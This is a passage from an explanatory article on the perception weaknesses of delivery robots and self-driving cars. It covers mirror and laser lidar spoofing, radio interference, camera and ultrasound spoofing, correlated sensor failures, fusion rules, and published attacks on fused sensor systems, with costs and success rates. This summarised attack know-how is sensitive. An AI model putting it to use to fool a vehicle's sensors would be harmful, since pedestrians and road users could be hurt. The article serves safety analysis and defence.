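MirrorGuard is promising for robots because it needs no extra sensor or training and processes a scan in 59 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. But it withholds points in the direction of a suspected mirror for about 0.7 seconds while it checks them. A robot at 5 mph travels 1.6 m in that time, so a person who steps in front of a shiny panel could appear on its map dangerously late. The defence also does not cover mirrors that hide objects, which are the greater danger to a pedestrian. Nor does it cover curved or moving mirrors, although Bouferroum and colleagues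 mention an existing attack that uses a moving mirror to disrupt localization.

### Radio waves and attacks on depth cameras

Radio waves can also falsify a lidar's readings. The sensor's wiring and circuits can act as antennas, and a strong radio signal can induce a voltage that resembles the one from a returning pulse. *PhantomLiDAR*, published in 2025, used electromagnetic interference on five commercial lidars to add points, remove them and in some cases switch the sensor off. Radio waves pass through plastic, so the attacker does not need a clear view of the lens, but the signal weakens quickly with distance. The usual protection is metal shielding and filters on cables. Checking only the returning light may not help if the interference enters the circuit after the light detector.

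A depth camera that projects a pattern of dots can mistake dots from another projector for its own. A time-of-flight camera can lose its distance readings if someone floods it with infrared light, and direct sunlight can have the same effect. The robot may then treat the area with missing readings as a drop and stop, or as open space and continue.

False matches can mislead a stereo camera, even though it does not depend on its own light. Bright lights can put a different spot in each of the camera's two pictures. If the software takes the two spots for the same object, it calculates a false distance from the shift between them. For the stereo camera described at the start, a false shift of 42 pixels makes an obstacle appear 2 m away. *DoubleStar*, a 2022 attack that works this way, made a commercial drone stop or drift off course. A robot that relies on stereo vision to avoid obstacles could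 stop for the same reason.

### Who could carry out such an attack?

Laser attacks require a line of sight, which is less certain on a sidewalk than on an open road because passers-by can block the beam to a lidar at knee or hip height. The road tests by Sato and colleagues also assumed flat ground and a known sensor height, so the device only had to turn from side to side. A robot that bounces over paving stones or drops off a curb would be harder to follow, although earlier low-speed tests had tracked a target both horizontally and vertically.

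How much an attacker needs to know about the sensor depends on the attack. An injection attack requires knowing the exact scan pattern, the simple removal attack requires almost no knowledge, and a mirror requires none. An attacker can often identify the lidar model by looking at it from outside or reading the company's publicity. Sato and colleagues estimate that their device costs about $2,300, plus more than $11,000 for general laboratory instruments, some of which could be replaced with cheaper ones. Building the device takes skill, and misusing it can endanger people's eyes. Everyone who might be exposed to the beam during the tests wore protective goggles, which pedestrians would not be wearing.

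Most people who want to interfere with a delivery robot seem to have little reason to spoof its sensors. They can stop it by standing in front of it or block its view by taping over a lens, and people in Chicago have tipped robots over. Spoofing makes more sense for someone who wants to remain unnoticed, such as a person staging an accident for compensation or a competitor trying to make a fleet look unreliable. Sato and colleagues suggest damage to a service's reputation as one possible motive for attacks on self-driving cars.

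Mirrors deserve more attention than lasers because they are cheap and silent, and an attack with one is hard to prove. Someone could leave a mirror on a sidewalk as if it were discarded furniture. An attack would probably do the most harm by distorting a robot's position estimate near a busy road, since a collision with a car can hurt more people than the robot could by itself.

In a warehouse, the attacker would usually need access to the building, but stopping the vehicles could be worth more to an extortionist. The experiments described here targeted 3D lidars, not the safety-rated scanners that stop industrial vehicles. An injected point inside a scanner's protective field should cause a safe stop. A successful removal attack would be more dangerous because the scanner would report free space where there is an obstacle. The 2025 edition of IEC 61496-3 includes tests for interference from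 other scanners, but a scanner that tolerates accidental pulses may still be vulnerable to pulses timed to deceive it. A buyer would have to ask the manufacturer for tests of deliberate attacks.

All the attacks described here are research demonstrations. The operators attributed the collisions in Chicago and Tallinn to clear glass, poor light, human judgement and a misread signal, not to interference with a sensor. Investigators with only the video might not recognise an attack, because people can't see laser pulses and a mirror may be gone by the time investigators arrive. The raw point cloud would be better evidence, since rapid removal pulses leave a distinctive random pattern in it. Operators would have to save that data after every unexplained collision to find out whether an attack had caused it.

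## Does combining sensors prevent these failures?

A robot with both a camera and a lidar should withstand an attack on either one, because a printed pattern does not change the lidar's point cloud and a laser aimed at the lidar does not erase a pedestrian from the camera's image. Having both should also help with ordinary failures such as darkness, which blinds a camera but not a lidar. Guesmi and Shafique (2024) write in *Navigating Threats* that self-driving cars combine sensors on the assumption that at least one will provide reliable information under most conditions. Clean glass is a common exception, since neither sensor detects it reliably.

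### Three sensors and one shared cause

Suppose a robot has three sensors and each misses one hazard in 1,000. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same hazard is

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁹,

or one in a billion. Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's misses come from a cause that defeats all three at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The joint miss rate is then almost exactly

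0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005,

or 5 in 100,000, which is 50,000 times higher. A fleet that encountered a million hazards a day would completely miss one every 1,000 days in the first case and 50 every day in the second.

Even if developers eliminated the other 95% of misses, the joint rate would still be 5 in 100,000. A fourth sensor would not lower it if the same cause made that sensor fail too. Serve's report that three sensors failed at once at a Chicago bus shelter is unsurprising under the second calculation, though the first would make it almost unbelievable.

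Independence also reduces the amount of testing needed. By the rule of three, a company needs three million encounters without a miss to show a miss rate below one in a million. If two independent systems can each detect a hazard alone, each only has to show a rate below one in 1,000, which takes about 3,700 encounters without a miss per system after adjusting for running two tests. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) relies on approximate independence to make testing feasible. It acknowledges that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but argues that the errors stay roughly independent if engineers count misses and false alarms separately. This is plausible for rain, which tends to make a camera miss objects and a lidar detect objects that aren't there, but it does not work for glass, because both sensors miss it.

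Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, measured how often separately trained neural networks fail together. They used small collections of handwritten characters and photographs, and varied the training data, the network design and the starting weights. Even the most diverse networks had a correlation close to 0.60 between their errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always fail together. For two detectors with the same miss rate p and correlation r,

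joint miss rate = p² + r × p × (1 − p).

With p = 0.001 and r = 0.6, the probability that both detectors miss a hazard is about 0.0006. The second detector catches only 40% of the hazards the first one misses, whereas an independent one would catch 99.9%.

These were simple classification tasks, so 0.60 is not an estimate for a robot's sensors. Gottschalk and colleagues also gave the networks different views of a 3D digit, as a stand-in for different sensors. This lowered the correlation, but not enough to give the full benefit of independence. Special training could reduce the correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate.

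### What the sensors on one robot share

Ordinary cameras, stereo cameras, time-of-flight cameras and lidar can all miss clean glass because they rely on light. Heavy rain weakens all of them too. On a small robot the sensors also sit close together, so one splash from a puddle can cover several of them. Rain in the air affects radar less, but water and dust on its cover can weaken it too, according to research reviewed in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026).

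Their review also covers faults in calibration and software, which can affect several healthy sensors at once. If a camera and a lidar share a bracket and a kick turns it by 3 degrees, both sensors place a post 5 m away about 26 cm to one side. Because they agree, the error looks like a correct measurement. If only the camera turns, and its focal length is 700 pixels, the lidar points land 37 pixels off in its image. That is half the width of a person at 5 m, so the software may fail to match the two detections. A timing error of a tenth of a second has a similar effect, since a cyclist at 18 km/h moves half a metre in that time.

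Training data is another shared cause of failure. If a company trains its image network and its lidar network on the same drives, and those drives contain few children or mobility scooters, both networks will tend to detect them less reliably.

Combining sensors can also hide a fault. Possenti and colleagues point out that fusion can compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying it. A robot with a failing lidar may drive normally for weeks on its cameras, until it meets a hazard that only a working lidar would have detected.

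Engineers can separate power supplies and software so that one breakdown does not spread, but physical limits are harder to separate. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) concludes that using sensors that work on different principles can reduce shared weaknesses but not eliminate them. A robot with more sensors also can't necessarily manage without one of them. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) distinguishes several sensors that feed one model of the surroundings from separate systems that can each interpret the surroundings alone. A model designed to use three sensors will probably not work well with two.

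### How software combines the readings

In early fusion, the software merges the camera and lidar data before a single network searches it for objects. The software calculates where each lidar point would appear in the camera image and attaches the image data from that spot to the point. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a point 5 m ahead and 1 m to the right lands 140 pixels right of the centre. In mid-level fusion, a separate network first processes each sensor's data, and the software then merges the intermediate results. With either method, developers usually write no rule for when the sensors disagree, so training determines which sensor has more influence.

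Late fusion runs a complete detector for each sensor and compares the results. If the lidar's box overlaps the camera's rectangle enough, the software treats them as one object. A rule or another network determines what happens to an object that only one detector found. Written rules are easier to debug and can include safety requirements, as Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) note in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*.

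A robot can also combine sensors in its obstacle map, where any sensor that measures a surface can mark a cell as occupied. The developer must decide which sensors are allowed to clear the cell again. Suppose an ultrasonic echo from a glass door makes the odds 4 to 1 that a cell is occupied, and each lidar beam that seems to cross the cell halves those odds. After three beams the odds are 1 to 2, and the map shows free space where only the ultrasonic sensor had detected the glass. Separate map layers prevent this if each sensor can clear only its own layer, but a false echo then stays on the map until the ultrasonic sensor clears it.

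### When the sensors disagree

The table compares three rules for a robot with three sensors. Each sensor is assumed to miss 1% of hazards and raise a false alarm on 0.1% of occasions, independently of the others. In the attack columns, the attacker controls one sensor and the other two work correctly.

| A hazard counts if reported by | Misses per million | False alarms per million | Attacker adds a false object | Attacker erases a real object |
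|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any sensor | 1 | 3,000 | Works | Fails |
| At least two sensors | 300 | 3 | Fails | Fails |
| All three sensors | 30,000 | 0.001 | Fails | Works |

Requiring two sensors to agree is a compromise that stops both attacks, but it can also discard a real hazard. If a camera and a lidar both miss a pane of glass, the rule rejects the ultrasonic sensor's correct detection. Yahia and colleagues give a similar example with two sensors. In poor light, a lidar may detect an obstacle that the camera cannot, and a rule that requires agreement would discard it as a phantom.

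On a sidewalk, it is usually better for a delivery robot to stop when any one of its sensors detects a hazard, because a false stop delays it only a few seconds. But anyone who can fool a single sensor can then stop the robot, which is dangerous on a crosswalk. A robot can also slow down when its sensors disagree. This shortens its stopping distance, so it can get closer to the object and collect better readings before it has to decide whether to stop.

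### Attacks on combined sensors

In 2021 Cao, Wang and colleagues showed that an object could be shaped so that a camera detector and a lidar detector both missed it. They used software to move points on the surface of a digital traffic cone, bench or toy car by about 3 cm on average, searching for a shape that neither detector would find. In 100 recorded street scenes with the object added digitally, both detectors missed the cone and the bench every time and the toy car at least 91% of the time. Random dents of similar size caused both to miss the object in only 8% of scenes. When both detectors missed the object, no rule for combining their outputs could have recovered it.

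There is less evidence from physical tests. The researchers printed a small altered cone and placed it on a model road in front of a real camera and lidar. Both detectors missed it at 18 of 20 positions, but they found an ordinary cone at 19. The full-size test used lidar without a camera, and the detector missed a specially shaped cube in 107 of 108 frames. In a driving simulator, a car running Baidu's Apollo software hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

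The attacker needed full knowledge of the networks. The attack kept the networks from recognising the cone, but the cone still reflected laser light, so a delivery robot that avoids any surface in its obstacle map might still stop for it.

An attacker may need to fool only one of the sensors. In *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023), adversarial patches aimed only at the camera cut the average precision of five camera-lidar systems from 82% to 35% in tests on a real-world dataset. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on the camera in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*. They altered recorded driving data one sensor at a time and ran it through five systems that combine cameras with radar. The table shows how much average precision fell in the two systems that detect objects.

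| Alteration | RADIANT | CRN |
|---|---|---|
| Strong blur on the front camera | 25% | 25% |
| 70% of radar points removed | 3% | 3% |
| False radar points added, equal to half the real ones | 2% | 7% |

The 25% probably understates the effect of blur, because the recordings come from a car with six cameras and the researchers blurred only the front one. Most kinds of strong blur lowered the scores to nearly the same level, which suggests that the front camera had become almost useless and the remaining performance came from the other cameras.

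The small effect of the radar attacks does not mean that radar can make up for a camera failure. Zhou and colleagues explain that such systems commonly find objects in the camera image first and keep only the radar readings that match them. This filters out false radar points, but it also means that the radar cannot add a pedestrian whom the camera has missed. Dust or dirt on a lens could cause the same problem without an attacker, and the researchers chose some of the blurs to imitate it.

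Attackers can also put the same false object into both sensors' data. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) added a false car or pedestrian to the camera image and lidar point cloud of 400 street scenes, at matching positions 20 to 40 m ahead. The detector reported the phantom in 342 scenes, or 85.5%. This was a simulation on recorded data, and a real attacker would have to spoof both sensors within about a tenth of a second while the vehicle moved. The detector was built around PointPillars, a network originally designed for lidar alone, so the false lidar points might have been enough without the matching image. The 85.5% therefore does not show how much the camera half of the attack contributed.

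*SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' perception and found that only a few examined attacks on combined sensors. One such attack, the frustum attack, exploits the fact that a single camera measures direction but not distance. The attacker places false lidar points in line with a real object but nearer or farther away, so that the rectangle drawn around the object in the camera image seems to confirm them.

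Some defences monitor the relationship between sensors. AION, described in *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, learns how camera and lidar data normally change together and raises an alarm when one stream lags behind the other. Given an attacked sequence and a normal one, it gives the attacked one the higher alarm score about 95% of the time when the attacker delays one sensor, and about 92% of the time for most attacks on both sensors. These are good results for a research detector, but a robot would run these checks all day and attacks are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate could make most alarms false. This kind of monitor also cannot detect a pane of glass that the camera and lidar both miss at the same time.

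### Backups that fail for different reasons

Adding a mediocre sensor can help more than duplicating an excellent one if it detects hazards the others miss. In the calculation at the start, all three sensors miss the same 50 hazards in a million. A fourth sensor that detects 60% of those would reduce the number missed to 20, while another camera that misses them all would leave it at 50.

Ultrasound is the obvious backup for detecting glass. To prevent a collision at 5 mph, the sensor must detect the pane from at least 2.4 m away. An echo from that distance returns in only 14 milliseconds, but a pane at an angle can reflect both the sound and the lidar beam away from the robot. A robot driving along a glass wall can therefore miss it with both sensors. Sensors facing several directions would reduce this problem.

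Attackers can also fool an ultrasound sensor by sending a false pulse that arrives before the real echo, so that the sensor reports an object closer than the real one. In *SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles*, Xu, Han and colleagues rate the device needed as costing less than $100, smaller than a mug and effective within 5 m. That range is short for attacking a car, but people on a sidewalk are normally that close to a robot. In their comparison, radar spoofing works from farther away but costs over $1,000. Hiding an obstacle from ultrasound is harder than adding a false one, because the real echo still returns unless noise drowns it out or soft material absorbs it. A robot can treat sudden noise as a sensor failure and stop.

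Radar is a better backup for detecting traffic than for detecting glass. It measures an approaching vehicle's speed directly and works in the dark, when a robot at a crossing may misread the signal. It helps only if the software can stop the robot from crossing based on radar alone, instead of discarding readings that don't match anything in the camera image. Reflections can make radar detect vehicles that aren't there, but the robot can wait at the curb until these false readings disappear.

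A bumper does not depend on light, sound or recognition, but it works well only at low speed. With the brakes assumed earlier and no delay, a robot can stop within 5 cm only if it is travelling at 0.45 metres per second or less. At that speed a 50 kg robot has about 5 joules of kinetic energy, compared with 125 at 5 mph. Slow zones around bus shelters would therefore make a bumper much more useful. Covering 10 m at 0.45 metres per second instead of 5 mph adds only about 18 seconds to a delivery.

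Slow zones require the robot to know where the glass is. A map of known panes can provide their locations even when every sensor misses them, and it suits a hospital or a hotel, where the glass seldom moves. The map does not show glass installed since its last update, such as a new shelter. It can also fail together with the lidar if the robot relies on lidar to locate itself, because a glass façade can both escape detection and shift the robot's estimated position. A wide margin around each pane compensates for small position errors but may leave too little room to pass on a narrow sidewalk.

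Remote operators can recognise a shelter from its shape and understand situations that the software cannot. But they depend on the robot's own cameras and can misjudge a route, as Coco's operator did. They also respond with a delay. If the video and the command together take 0.3 seconds to travel and the operator takes 1.5 seconds to react, a robot moving at 5 mph covers 4 m before it starts to brake and 5.3 m before it stops. That is more than twice the distance it needs when its own software detects the hazard.

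That estimate assumes the operator is already watching. An operator who divides their attention equally among five robots has a one in five chance of looking at the right one at a given moment, and a robot that has missed a hazard sends no alert. Even a robot in obvious trouble may wait too long for help, like the one on the Miami railway crossing. Operators are more useful when the robot has already stopped somewhere safe. A robot that halts on the sidewalk because its ultrasonic sensor and lidar give conflicting readings can wait half a minute for someone to look at the camera image.
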